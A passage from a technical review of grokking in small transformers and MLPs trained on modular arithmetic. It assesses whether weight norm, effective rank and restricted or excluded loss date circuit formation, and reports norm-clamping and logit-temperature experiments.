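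In a network like this one, one part of the circuit appears some 50,000 steps before the other, so a single date for circuit formation makes little sense. In a separate run, the network grokked in two phases because it learned different representations at different times. The total norm cannot separate such parts.

A more specific problem with embedding rank is that circuit formation by itself increases the rank the network needs, because each representation it learns adds directions. Measured rank can fall during this time only because other directions are disappearing. The main network's embedding and unembedding matrices could have had rank 120 but ended with rank 17, with one direction for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard one. In some networks with small hidden layers, the sign representation vanished late in training and a larger one replaced it. Every alternative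 needs at least 16 directions, so the required rank must have risen by at least 15 in networks that had already generalized.

Chughtai and colleagues also found that, across 50 seeds, networks learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one of the same size, even though the related one performs better at a fixed weight norm. Weight decay evidently doesn't always lead to the most efficient circuit, so a network can complete a circuit without reaching the lowest norm at which it could solve the task. This complicates the use of the norm as a proxy for circuit formation.

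### Timing across 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97, with 2,822 training pairs and the same learning rate and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues. Of these, 29 grokked within the budget of 25,000 steps. All 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, defined here as the first checkpoint with at least 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Because the onset varied much more than the time of memorization, the runs can be used to test which of the two events a proxy follows.

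The runs saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. The measurements included the effective rank of $W_{in}$ (the MLP's input weight matrix), restricted and excluded loss, and the output direction count of four matrices.

To find the output direction count of a matrix, they kept its k largest singular values, set the others to zero and left the rest of the network alone. Let $f$ be the table of the original logits on the test inputs and $f_{[k]}$ the table after the change, with each input's mean logit subtracted because it does not affect the probabilities. The count is the smallest k for which

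$$\lVert f_{[k]}-f\rVert_F \le 0.1\,\lVert f\rVert_F.$$

A more common method is to delete directions until accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra object that the resulting count depends on the margin, the lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one. If training doubles the margin, it takes a larger disturbance to change any answer. An accuracy-based count can therefore fall while the logits still depend on as many directions as before, as happened in their MLP.

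The output direction count can overstate how many directions the logits depend on, because it adds directions from the largest singular value to the smallest. If the logits depend on a direction with a small singular value, the count also includes every direction with a larger one, even those the logits don't depend on.

The table gives the average timing of each change relative to the onset, with standard deviations across the 29 runs. "Half-way" means that half of the change between 3,000 steps before the onset and the end of the period that Mehendale and Chopra examined had occurred.

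| Event | Steps from the onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss half-way down | −1,966 ± 647 |
| Late fall in the effective rank of $W_{in}$ begins | −1,888 ± 992 |
| Excluded loss half-way up | −1,026 ± 646 |
| Output direction count of $W_{out}$ half-way down | −957 ± 328 |
| Output direction count of $W_{in}$ half-way down | −862 ± 503 |
| Output direction count of $W_U$ half-way down | −741 ± 375 |
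| Output direction count of the embedding half-way down | +26 ± 488 |
| Effective rank of $W_{in}$ falls fastest | +905 ± 506 |

The fastest fall in effective rank closely followed the onset throughout the range. Across runs, their timings had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.02, so a run that grokked 5,000 steps later also compressed about 5,000 steps later. Mehendale and Chopra defined this measure using the first 14 grokked runs, where the average lag was 964 steps. When they checked it on 15 new seeds, the lag was 850 steps, which makes it unlikely that they had fitted the definition to the result.

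The true lag may be somewhat longer because the fastest fall was located after averaging the rank over five neighboring checkpoints. In a test on artificial data, this procedure placed a sudden drop 500 steps too early but correctly placed a drop spread over 1,000 steps.

Restricted loss still leads effective rank by about 2,000 steps or more when both curves are measured at their half-way points, instead of one at its half-way point and the other at its steepest. Effective rank had 63% of its late fall still to come at the onset, so it reached the half-way point of that fall later.

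The start of the fall looks more promising as a marker, because on average it came at nearly the same time as the halfway point of restricted loss. However, its timing varied much more. Mehendale and Chopra also defined it as the point where the fall reaches 20% of its fastest rate, so nobody can identify it until the fastest fall has passed. It also gives no advance notice, because test accuracy had already reached 10% by then in 28 of the 29 runs. In the median run, accuracy reached that level 1,750 steps earlier.

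### Why rank falls after the outputs stop needing it

In the matrix $W_{in}$, the output direction count had completed half of its drop 862 steps before the onset, while effective rank fell fastest 905 steps after it. The network's outputs therefore stopped depending on many directions well before the matrix lost them.

Weight decay is a plausible reason for the delay. Once a direction no longer affects the loss, it receives almost no gradient and shrinks only by the decay factor of 0.999 per step, so it halves in size in about 700 steps. Over the 1,767 steps between the two dates, it would shrink to 17% of its original size, which is roughly where a direction begins to matter much less to effective rank. This calculation assumes the directions lose their gradient all at once, so it explains only the order of magnitude of the delay. It still suggests that the delay depends on the learning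 rate and weight decay, and that the 905 steps do not apply to other settings.

The embedding, whose rank is the usual rank proxy, was the last of the four matrices to change, even counting only directions that affect the outputs. Its output direction count averaged 19.9 at 500 steps before the onset and 8.6 at 3,000 steps after it. The count had reached its halfway point before the onset in only 11 of the 29 runs, compared with 28 or 29 for each of the other three matrices.

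A count based on the weights alone responds even less. Mehendale and Chopra counted the singular directions that carry 99% of each matrix's sum of squared singular values and compared different runs at the same training step. At step 10,000, the embedding averaged 47.8 such directions in the 17 runs that had not reached their onset and 39.0 in the 12 that had passed it. For $W_{in}$, the averages were 77.2 and 42.8. The average was thus 45% lower past the onset for $W_{in}$, but only 18% lower for the embedding. Even after generalization, the embedding still had about 30 directions by this measure, although about eight were enough to reproduce the outputs.

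### The decay of the starting weights

An earlier drop in effective rank precedes the late one. It is at least as large and happens in every run, whether or not the network later groks. By step 4,000, weight decay has shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their original size, and the effective rank of $W_{in}$ has dropped to a plateau at about 60% of its initial value.

Weight decay lowers effective rank here because gradients maintain some directions while the remaining random components shrink. This would happen with any solution that uses fewer directions than random weights do, including one that memorizes the training data.

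In the runs that grokked, effective rank then fell by another 60% from the plateau, to about 24% of its starting value. The first fall accounts for 40 of the 76 percentage points lost, and the second for 36. Anyone who plots the whole curve without knowing that it combines two falls will see more than half of the compression happen thousands of steps before most runs generalize, and may conclude that low rank comes first.

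Mehendale and Chopra measure compression only after step 4,000, which avoids the mistake of counting the earlier decay. With that decay included, only 31% of the decrease in $W_{in}$ and 22% of the embedding's compression come after the onset. Most of the embedding's compression before the onset has to do with the starting weights. The early decay ends at about the same step in every run, while the onset varies by up to 14,500 steps, which is the clearest sign that the decay is unrelated to the circuit.

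The same decay would have affected the main run of Nanda and colleagues, who used the same learning rate and weight decay. Step 4,000 lies well inside their circuit-formation phase. Effective rank in that run would probably have fallen substantially early in the phase, while restricted loss was also falling, but the timing would have been a coincidence.

The coincidence is less severe for the weight norm than for the effective rank, because the norm is computed from the sum of squared weights. After the first 1,400 steps, the leftover starting weights add very little to that sum, but their many small singular values can still raise the effective rank long afterwards.

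### Weaknesses of restricted and excluded loss

These comparisons treat restricted and excluded loss as the standard, but both have problems. One is that the key frequencies come from the finished network, so restricted loss ignores the contribution of any frequency that the network uses for a while and later abandons. The networks that dropped the sign representation late in training show that such replacements occur.

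The choice of how many frequencies to use is another source of error. Mehendale and Chopra used the embedding's five strongest frequencies in every run, although the embedding typically has only about four main ones. In one run they examined closely, five frequencies carried 88% of the power of the logits, so a restricted loss based on five frequencies leaves out the other 12%.

Group composition avoids part of the difficulty because a finite group has a fixed list of representations that can be written down before training starts. Chughtai and colleagues tracked the correlation of the logits with all six nontrivial representations of the group they studied from the beginning of training. One could similarly track every frequency in modular addition, but would still have to decide which frequencies belong to the circuit.

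The two groups also filter the logits differently. Nanda and colleagues select waves in the inputs a and b, while Mehendale and Chopra select waves across the candidate answers c, keeping those at the key frequencies however they depend on a and b. In principle, a network could memorize each training answer's phase at the five key frequencies without adding a and b. Because Mehendale and Chopra evaluate the loss on training pairs, such a network would have a low restricted loss by their definition but a high one by Nanda and colleagues' definition.

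Every run had fitted its training data by step 250, yet restricted loss was still falling many thousands of steps later, so memorization of this kind cannot fully explain their results. But memorization could have made the circuit look somewhat more complete than it was.

The choice of window creates a bias in the opposite direction. The half-way points in the table are measured within a window that opens 3,000 steps before the onset, when restricted loss already averaged 2.09. Uniform guessing among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.57. If restricted loss started near that level, more than half of its decline came before the window opened. Measured over the whole run, its half-way point would probably fall more than 3,000 steps before the onset, and effective rank would lag further behind the circuit than the table suggests.

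The two papers interpret the rise in excluded loss differently. Nanda and colleagues treat it as a sign of circuit formation, as the network moves from memorization to the circuit. Mehendale and Chopra think it rises because the memorizing components are being removed. The output direction counts of three matrices fall at the same time, so they attribute that fall to cleanup.

The size of the loss favors the first reading. If the memorizing components simply faded away, the logits left after removing the key frequencies would approach zero, and the loss would approach 4.57. It averaged 4.8 when the window opened and 16.6 at 500 steps before the onset. A loss of 16.6 means that the remaining logits must favor wrong answers on many training pairs, and the key-frequency part must outweigh them. This fits a network that depends more and more on its circuit, and the removal of memorizing components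 alone would not easily explain it. A few very wrong answers can raise the average loss a lot, however, so some memorized pairs may well have survived until later.

On this reading, the outputs come to depend on fewer directions of the later matrices toward the end of circuit formation. The same happens with the embedding later, at the onset. Cleanup would begin roughly where excluded loss stops rising, a few hundred steps before the onset, and would include the fastest fall in effective rank.

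For operations other than addition, a short list of key frequencies can be inadequate from the start. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on a range of operations modulo 97. For subtraction, the embedding used a few frequencies, much as it does for addition. But when they calculated the loss from the significant frequencies alone, and from logits with single frequencies removed, they found that the network also depended subtly on the other frequencies. A restricted loss that discards those frequencies would therefore understate what the network has learned.

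For multiplication, Furuta and colleagues found no short list of frequencies, because the embedding used every frequency about equally. This may be partly due to the order in which the numbers were arranged. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents modulo 96. A clock for multiplication should therefore place the numbers in the order of their exponents, as Mehendale and Chopra did when they analyzed MLPs trained on this task. Frequencies computed in the ordinary order can look spread out even when the network uses only a few clocks, so the reliability of the attribution depends on the choice of waves.

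Furuta and colleagues also proposed a measure that does not need a list of key frequencies. This measure is the share of sine and cosine components in the embedding that are larger than half the largest one. For addition and subtraction, the share fell during training, and its curve turned at almost the same time as test accuracy leveled off. Like the Gini coefficient, it describes how concentrated the embedding is and changes late.

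### Which event each quantity dates

Restricted loss detects the circuit earliest. Excluded loss detects it somewhat later, when the network has come to depend on it. The weight norm falls during circuit formation, but its sharp drop marks cleanup. The effective rank of $W_{in}$ falls fastest about 900 steps after the network has generalized.

A late marker can still be useful if its delay is constant. On average, the effective rank of $W_{in}$ fell fastest 2,871 steps after the half-way point of restricted loss. If the timings of these two events vary independently around the onset, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 820 steps. Someone training more transformers of the same kind could therefore subtract about 2,900 steps from the point where rank fell fastest and usually get within 1,000 steps of the half-way point. The correction would not transfer to a different architecture,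 since the effective rank of the MLP's first layer fell fastest almost 10,000 steps after the onset.

The embedding can't be corrected in this way, because Mehendale and Chopra did not date the fastest fall of its effective rank. Its output direction count can be used to date the onset itself, about 2,000 steps after restricted loss was halfway down, but computing that count requires running the network repeatedly with parts of the matrix removed. The embedding's effective rank takes less compute, but most of its fall in these runs happened before the onset and reflects the decay of the starting weights.

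## Comparing weight norm across training conditions

In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the weight norm fell while the circuit formed, but that run used one weight decay, one learning rate and one loss function. Researchers often want to compare networks that differ in these settings. The norm would be useful for such comparisons only if networks generalized at about the same norm whatever the settings, or at least if the norm fell every time a network generalized.

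### The idea of a critical norm

The idea that networks generalize at a particular norm goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which studied loss as a function of weight norm. Training loss is L-shaped, high at very small norms and low everywhere else, while test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at a moderate norm. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at a norm where test loss is still high, and it generalizes only once weight decay has shrunk its weights to the bottom of the U.

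Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (a different paper from Truong's *At-Grok Is Not Converged*), summarize what this account predicts about timing. If weight decay is the only regularizer, the norm shrinks roughly exponentially, at a rate γ proportional to the amount of weight decay. The time needed to reach a critical norm $w_c$ is then

$$t_c \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\theta(0)\rVert}{w_c}.$$

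Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay before generalization. If all networks generalized at the same weight norm $w_c$, the norm would show how close any run was to generalizing.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, looked for such a value in six networks, with one seed each. All six learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the pairs, with cross-entropy and weight decay. The MLPs used gradient descent with momentum, and the transformers used AdamW. Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square weight (the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights) instead of the total norm. At the onset of grokking, defined as 99% test accuracy, it averaged 0.0219 in the five networks of width 512, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. They conclude that width probably sets the threshold, while the architecture, optimizer and activation function affect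 only how soon the network reaches it.

The table lists their results. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The last column gives the total norm, calculated from the root-mean-square weight and the number of weights each architecture implies. That number is about 181,000 for the narrow MLP, 1.15 million for the wide ones and 3.25 million for the transformers.

| Network | Weight decay | Delay (steps) | Root-mean-square weight at onset | Total norm at onset |
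|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU MLP, width 256 | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 | 29.6 |
| GELU MLP, width 512 | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 | 25.3 |
| GELU MLP, width 512 | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 | 24.1 |
| ReLU MLP, width 512 | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 | 23.5 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 | 45.8 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 | 28.9 |

The three wide MLPs agree to within 8% in either unit, but the agreement between MLPs and transformers depends on the unit. Switching to total norm raises the standard deviation across the five wide networks from 14.5% to 28% of their mean, and the narrow MLP no longer stands out. Neither unit is obviously right for comparing networks of different sizes.

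The two transformers differ only in weight decay, and the one with more decay had a 37% lower norm at its onset. This is the largest gap among the five wide networks, and it comes from changing the setting that researchers vary most often.

Manir and Rupa stress that a ReLU and a GELU network generalized at nearly the same weight norm, even though the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. But the ReLU network also had half the weight decay, and it took 3.3 times as long as the GELU network with the same decay.

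The timing formula does not fit these runs either. In the transformer with a weight decay of 1, decay alone would have reduced the root-mean-square weight from its initial 0.126 to 0.0254 in about 1,600 steps, but the network took more than 58,000. Gradient updates must have counteracted the decay for most of that time, so the norm at the onset probably reflects a balance between the loss and weight decay.

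Manir and Rupa examined the embeddings of two MLPs and a transformer after training. The five strongest frequencies held about 75% of the Fourier power in the MLPs and 98.5% in the transformer. This suggests that the networks learned the familiar kind of solution, but it does not show when the circuit formed.

### A threshold that moves with the settings

Truong and colleagues found a much narrower range when they changed one setting at a time. They trained a GELU MLP with learned embeddings, using AdamW, and recorded the total weight norm when test accuracy first reached 90%. With p = 59 and a weight decay of 1, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 for training sets containing 30% to 65% of all pairs. With a weight decay of 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to reach 90% accuracy varied sevenfold.

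The choice of accuracy threshold made little difference because accuracy rises steeply at the transition while the norm declines slowly. The norm was 55.0 at 80% test accuracy and 54.2 at 95%.

The weight norm at the onset of generalization was about 63 with a weight decay of 0.3, 55 with a decay of 1 and 49 with a decay of 3. It also grew with the size of the task, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97. A network with p = 59 and a norm of 55 is therefore just beginning to generalize if its weight decay is 1, has not yet reached the onset if the decay is 3, and is already past it if the decay is 0.3.

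Even with identical settings, the norm can be ambiguous because it rises before it falls. The initialization that Truong and colleagues describe gives a starting norm of about 20. The norm then climbs above 55 as the network memorizes, peaks near step 340 in the run they plot, and falls under weight decay. The network therefore passes its supposed critical norm twice, the first time while it is still memorizing.

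Truong and colleagues tracked how unequal the embedding's Fourier components were and found that this inequality rose while the weight norm fell. They claim only that the two changes coincided. When they held the norm at other values, networks still generalized, so generalization does not require a specific value even within one setting.

Layer normalization makes the total norm even less useful. In a one-layer attention model with normalization, the total norm at the onset varied by 15 to 17% across training-set sizes, while the norm of the unembedding varied by only 3 to 5%. This is expected because normalization largely cancels the size of the earlier weights but not the unembedding's. Manir and Rupa's transformers also use layer normalization, which is another reason not to conclude much from the agreement between their total norms and those of the MLPs.

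### Falling norms across many settings

Even if the norm at generalization varies between settings, a rule that it always lies below the norm at memorization would still be useful. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained ReLU MLPs with AdamW on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of task, width, training-set size, learning rate and weight decay. Kataria then followed the norm in 20 runs, chosen to include fast, medium and slow generalization. Fourteen of them had a real delay between memorization and generalization, and in all fourteen the norm was lower at the onset of generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42.

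All these runs used a weight decay of at least 0.1, so a falling norm is expected. It would be more informative to compare them with runs that memorized but never generalized. Of the 356 runs that Kataria completed, 59 did not reach the onset within 150,000 steps, but the norm comparison excludes them. If the norm fell just as much in those runs, a fall in fourteen out of fourteen would be very weak evidence that the norm tracks circuit formation.

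The norm at memorization did not predict when the network would generalize. Its rank correlation with the step at which generalization began was 0.06, although with only 14 runs the true correlation could be as large as 0.5 in either direction. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, but a higher learning rate or more weight decay can speed up both, so this pattern could appear even if the norm had no influence on generalization.

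Kataria conjectures that networks generalize once the norm has fallen to some fixed fraction of its value at memorization, between 0.3 and 0.5. The middle half of the fourteen ratios ran from 0.31 to 0.54, which leaves the other half outside that range. The fit to all 297 runs that generalized is also hard to reconcile with simple shrinkage. In that fit, the step of the onset is proportional to

$$H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64},$$

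where H is the width, D the fraction of pairs used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If the networks simply waited for weight decay to shrink the norm by a fixed factor, the exponents of η and λ would both be −1. Instead, doubling the weight decay shortens the time to the onset by about 36%. Doubling the training set shortens it by about 76%, even though training-set size hardly affected the norm at the onset in the experiments of Truong and colleagues.

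The power law explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the onset time, so the exponents are only rough estimates. Kataria also uses test accuracy, not the state of the circuit, to determine when generalization occurs.

### Generalization while the norm rises

Every run so far in this comparison used weight decay, which pushes the norm down. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer MLP on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay. The network still grokked, and its norm increased during training. The researchers tracked loss and accuracy in this run and did not isolate a circuit. That matters less than usual here, because a norm that rises from memorization to generalization also rises while the mechanism forms, whenever that happens.

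Their second example comes with a record of the mechanism. The network has to learn a function of D input numbers that depends on only one direction β,

$$y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2,$$

from a fixed set of examples. It computes

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(h_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}h_i^2\Bigr),\qquad h_i=w_i\cdot x,$$

where α sets the scale of the output and ε sets the strength of the quadratic part. Kumar and colleagues trained it by plain gradient descent on squared error, without any penalty on the weights.

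At first the weights barely move relative to their size, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features stay fixed at their random initialization. Researchers call this lazy training. Such a model can fit the examples, but it needs on the order of D² of them to generalize, while a network that changes its features needs only on the order of D. With a training set between these two sizes, the network first fits its data without generalizing, then its weights turn toward β and test loss falls.

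Kumar and colleagues measured this alignment and the weight norm in the same run, and both increased, probably because learning adds weight along β while nothing removes the random weights in other directions. Looking for a falling norm would therefore miss the learning in this setting.

They also offer another explanation for the results that inspired the idea of a critical norm. Large initial weights make training lazier, which delays generalization. Multiplying the network's output by a constant α has the same effect without enlarging the weights, and a larger α lengthened the delay in the polynomial task. So when a run with a larger initial norm generalizes later, the norm may matter only because it changes how quickly the network learns new features.

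Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report rising norms in a transformer under rather special conditions. They study networks trained on less data than grokking normally requires, which for modular addition and subtraction means about 25% of the pairs or less. They use distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher had already generalized modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. The student's loss combined a distillation term with a variant of cross-entropy that avoids numerical problems.

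With 20% of the pairs, the student generalized both under AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and under Adam with no weight decay, while its norm continued to rise. Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm. Their evidence supports this only for students with a teacher, because without distillation, Adam with no weight decay did not produce grokking within 15,000 steps, even with 30% of the pairs. The teacher's probabilities contain information about the task that the correct answers alone do not, so the student may not have needed the slow replacement of memorization that weight decay normally drives. Singh and colleagues judge success by test accuracy, so it is unclear whether the student built the same circuit as its teacher.

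### Penalties on other properties

Like removing weight decay, penalizing a property of the weights other than their usual norm can break the link between norm and generalization. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a ReLU MLP on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs and tried three penalties. The first was the usual penalty on the weight norm, and the second was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favors sparse solutions with many weights at zero. The third was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favors low rank.

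All three produced grokking. In the run with the sparsity penalty, the weight norm did not decline steadily after memorization and even increased without harming test accuracy. As in most of these studies, accuracy is the only evidence of what the network learned. Reaching high accuracy on the unseen 60% of pairs requires some general mechanism for addition, but the curves do not show which one.

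Notsawo and colleagues also prove a two-phase result for a broad class of penalties, similar to the one Boursier and colleagues prove for weight decay. Under certain conditions on the loss near initialization, the second phase takes a number of steps inversely proportional to ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β is now the strength of the penalty. The weight norm has no special role in the proof. It is the quantity to track under weight decay because weight decay penalizes it. Under a sparsity penalty, the natural quantity to track would be the sum of absolute weights.

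The wrong solution can have a lower norm than the right one. Suppose a linear model has two weights, the true weights are (1, 0), and the only training example requires $2a_1+a_2=2$. The lowest-norm solution is (0.8, 0.4), with a norm of 0.89. The true weights also fit the example but have a norm of 1. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would be lower for the true weights, where the sum is 1, than for the other solution, where it is 1.2.

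Notsawo and colleagues study the same problem at a larger scale, where the model must use a limited number of measurements to recover a long vector that is mostly zeros. With weight decay alone, the error on the true vector changes abruptly late in training, but the model does not recover the vector. Someone who knew only that weight decay had reduced the norm could easily mistake this for grokking.

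### When generalization collapses again

Without weight decay, the norm can also keep growing long after a network has generalized. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) followed such a network for ten million steps. They trained a three-layer ReLU MLP to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 images, using AdamW, squared error and no weight decay. After about 100,000 steps, test accuracy began to rise quickly. It peaked near one million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking.

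The weight norm rose throughout, both while the network was improving and while it was getting worse, so its direction could not distinguish the two. In a control run with a weight decay of 0.01, the norm fell or leveled off, and test accuracy dropped only slightly before settling near its peak.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports average norms for a similar network with smaller initial weights. The norm was 17.5 before generalization, 16.8 during it and 27.6 after the collapse, while average test accuracy went from 49% to 89% and then to 62%. Accuracy therefore rose by 40 percentage points while the norm fell by only 4%. The norm changed much more after the collapse, but a rising norm would not be a reliable warning of collapse, because in the paper's main experiment the norm also rose while accuracy improved.

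The 2026 paper also contains a modular-addition transformer with the same dimensions as the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. In this case Prakash and Martin examined the logits as well. For every offset Δ, they averaged the logit of the answer a + b + Δ over all pairs and subtracted the overall mean:

$$k(\Delta)=\frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{a,b}\text{logit}_{a+b+\Delta}(a,b)-\text{mean}.$$

If the network uses clocks, k is a sum of cosines at the key frequencies, and their amplitudes measure how strongly the circuit contributes to the logits. Prakash and Martin computed k at three checkpoints, where test accuracy was 13%, 100% and 60%. The same three frequencies dominated each time. At 13% accuracy, the strongest frequency already had about 65% of its amplitude at 100% accuracy. After accuracy collapsed to 60%, its amplitude was almost seven times as large as at 100%.

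So the circuit was well developed before the network generalized, and it remained after generalization failed. Other parts of the logits must have grown enough to override it on many test pairs. If those parts favor different answers for different pairs, they don't show up in the average over all pairs, so this kind of attribution wouldn't have detected the collapse either. Detecting the collapse requires comparing the circuit's contribution with the rest of the logits.

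The three frequencies' share of the embedding's Fourier power did change, from about 28% at the first checkpoint to 89% at the second and 12% at the third. Some activations also became much larger. From the second checkpoint to the third, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of each attention head's keys (the vectors that determine where the head attends) grew 43- to 94-fold.

Prakash and Martin overstate the collapse when they describe it as a return to chance, which would be 10% accuracy on the digits and less than 1% on addition modulo 113. Their preferred warning sign is a set of unusually large eigenvalues that remain after one shuffles the entries of a weight matrix. In the 2026 paper, these eigenvalues appear in both networks only once generalization has begun to fail.

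### When two runs can be compared

The weight norms of two runs can be compared if the runs have the same task, architecture, initialization, loss and weight decay. Both must also have fitted their training data and passed the peak that the norm reaches during memorization. The run with the lower norm is then probably closer to generalizing. Experiments by Truong and colleagues suggest that the comparison still holds when the runs differ in learning rate or training-set size, at least in an MLP with enough weight decay, but the evidence comes from a single recent preprint.

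In models with layer normalization, the unembedding norm is the better choice. Comparing a dense network with a sparse one is unreliable even when their norms are equal, because Truong and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues in which a sparse subnetwork generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. Varma and colleagues found that norms vary with the random seed, so small differences between single runs mean little, and averages over several seeds are safer.

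If the runs differ in weight decay, each needs its own reference value, such as the norm at which networks with that decay begin to generalize. Without weight decay, or with a different penalty, there is no reason to assume that the run with the lower norm is more advanced. Where a comparison is legitimate, it ranks runs by how close they are to generalizing, because reports of a critical norm date the transition by test accuracy. Researchers still have to check the logits in that setting before concluding that one run has the more complete circuit.

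## Experiments that hold or change the weight norm

In most runs with weight decay, the norm falls as the network approaches generalization. The falling norm may cause generalization or result from it, or weight decay may drive both separately. Recording more such runs cannot distinguish these possibilities because the norm and the circuit change together, so researchers have to set the norm themselves and see how generalization responds.

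Truong and colleagues held the norm at chosen values for most of training. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, then changed the size of the logits while keeping the norm fixed. Both papers are preprints from June 2026 with the same first author, and neither has been independently replicated. Both studies measured generalization by test accuracy and did not intervene on the circuit.

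### The norm clamp

The main experiment used an MLP with p = 59, 40% of the pairs as training data and a weight decay of 1. Truong and colleagues first let the network train freely and recorded its norm at the onset of grokking, which was about 54.5. In new runs, they rescaled all the weight matrices after every update:

$$W \leftarrow \rho\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert_c}{\lVert W\rVert}\,W.$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_c$ is the free-run norm at the onset, and ρ is the chosen multiple of it, so ρ = 1.15 holds the norm 15% above that value. Each clamped run had the same starting weights and training pairs as its free counterpart, and the clamp began only after the network had memorized its training data.

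The clamp fixes the total norm but lets the optimizer shift norm between layers, and the optimizer did so about as much as in training without the clamp. Because the clamp and weight decay both multiply every matrix by a common factor, the clamp cancels almost all the effect of weight decay. The loss gradients alone then rearrange the weights.

The table gives the median number of steps to the onset at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

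| ρ | Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

If generalization required the norm to fall to about 54.5, the networks in the last two rows would never have generalized. They did, but it took much longer. In a finer sweep at the lower learning rate, with nine norms from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25, the time to the onset closely followed

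$$T \propto e^{7.64\rho}.$$

Adding a tenth of the onset norm therefore roughly doubles the wait. The exponential fits less well at high learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.008, going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.00 multiplies the time by 2.1 and going from 1.00 to 1.15 multiplies it by 6.4, whereas an exponential would give the same factor for both increases.

For values of p from 41 to 71, the exponent ranged from 7.9 down to 7.1, and Truong and colleagues treat it as a single constant of about 7.5. It was 15.5 in a one-layer attention model without layer normalization, where raising the held norm by 15% delayed the onset from 6,608 to 73,966 steps. However, with p = 31, a network held at a very low norm (ρ = 0.85) memorized its training data but did not generalize within the training budget, perhaps because its weights were too small to express the solution.

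Holding the norm low had about the same effect as stronger weight decay. When Truong and colleagues trained networks without clamping the norm, using decays from 1 to 8, the norm and time at the onset were related in the same way as in the low-norm clamped runs. They argue that no amount of weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm runs. But this comparison leaves out weaker decay. With a decay of 0.3, their unclamped runs reached the onset at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15.

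### Rescaling the weights once

Rescaling the weights once has little effect on onset time. Truong and colleagues did this between memorization and generalization, setting the norm to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its onset value, and then let training continue freely. The median onset time stayed within about 15% of that of the free run. By contrast, holding the norm at different values between ρ = 0.90 and 1.15 changed the onset time by a factor of 7.3.

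After a single change to the weight norm, the optimizer and weight decay bring it back toward its usual path. The same happened when training started from smaller weights, so a low initial norm did not speed up generalization. Because the delay depends on the norm over thousands of steps, the norm at one checkpoint is a poor predictor of when generalization begins, even when the norm strongly affects the timing.

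### High norms and rounding errors

At ρ = 1.30, networks generalized sooner than the exponential predicts, in about 70% of the predicted time for p = 59 and 39% for p = 41. Truong and colleagues describe this as saturation and conclude that high norms delay generalization without preventing it. With a learning rate of 0.001, no network with p = 59 generalized before step 20,000 at this norm, so in a shorter experiment these networks would have appeared never to generalize.

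Rounding errors may explain part of the saturation. In 32-bit arithmetic, if the correct logit exceeds all the others by more than about 17, its computed probability rounds to exactly 1 and its gradient vanishes, an effect known as softmax collapse. Truong tested this by repeating two of the high-norm experiments in 64-bit arithmetic. At ρ = 1.15, there was no collapse, and the onset came at about 12,000 to 13,000 steps in both versions. At ρ = 1.25, collapse affected 31% of the training examples in the 32-bit version, which generalized after about 25,000 steps. The 64-bit version had not generalized by step 60,000.

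The exponential is therefore well supported up to ρ = 1.15. Above that, more precise arithmetic might produce even longer delays than the exponential predicts, instead of saturation. It is also unclear whether a sufficiently high norm prevents generalization altogether.

### Changing the logit scale at a fixed norm

Larger weights usually produce larger logits, so the clamp alone cannot show which of the two delays generalization. To separate them, Truong divided the vector of logits z by a fixed temperature τ before computing the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so changing it does not change the norm. The effective logit scale is the length of z/τ, averaged over all pairs and seeds at the onset.

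The table shows results under cross-entropy, with 12 seeds per row. The first row differs slightly from the corresponding clamp result above because it comes from separate runs.

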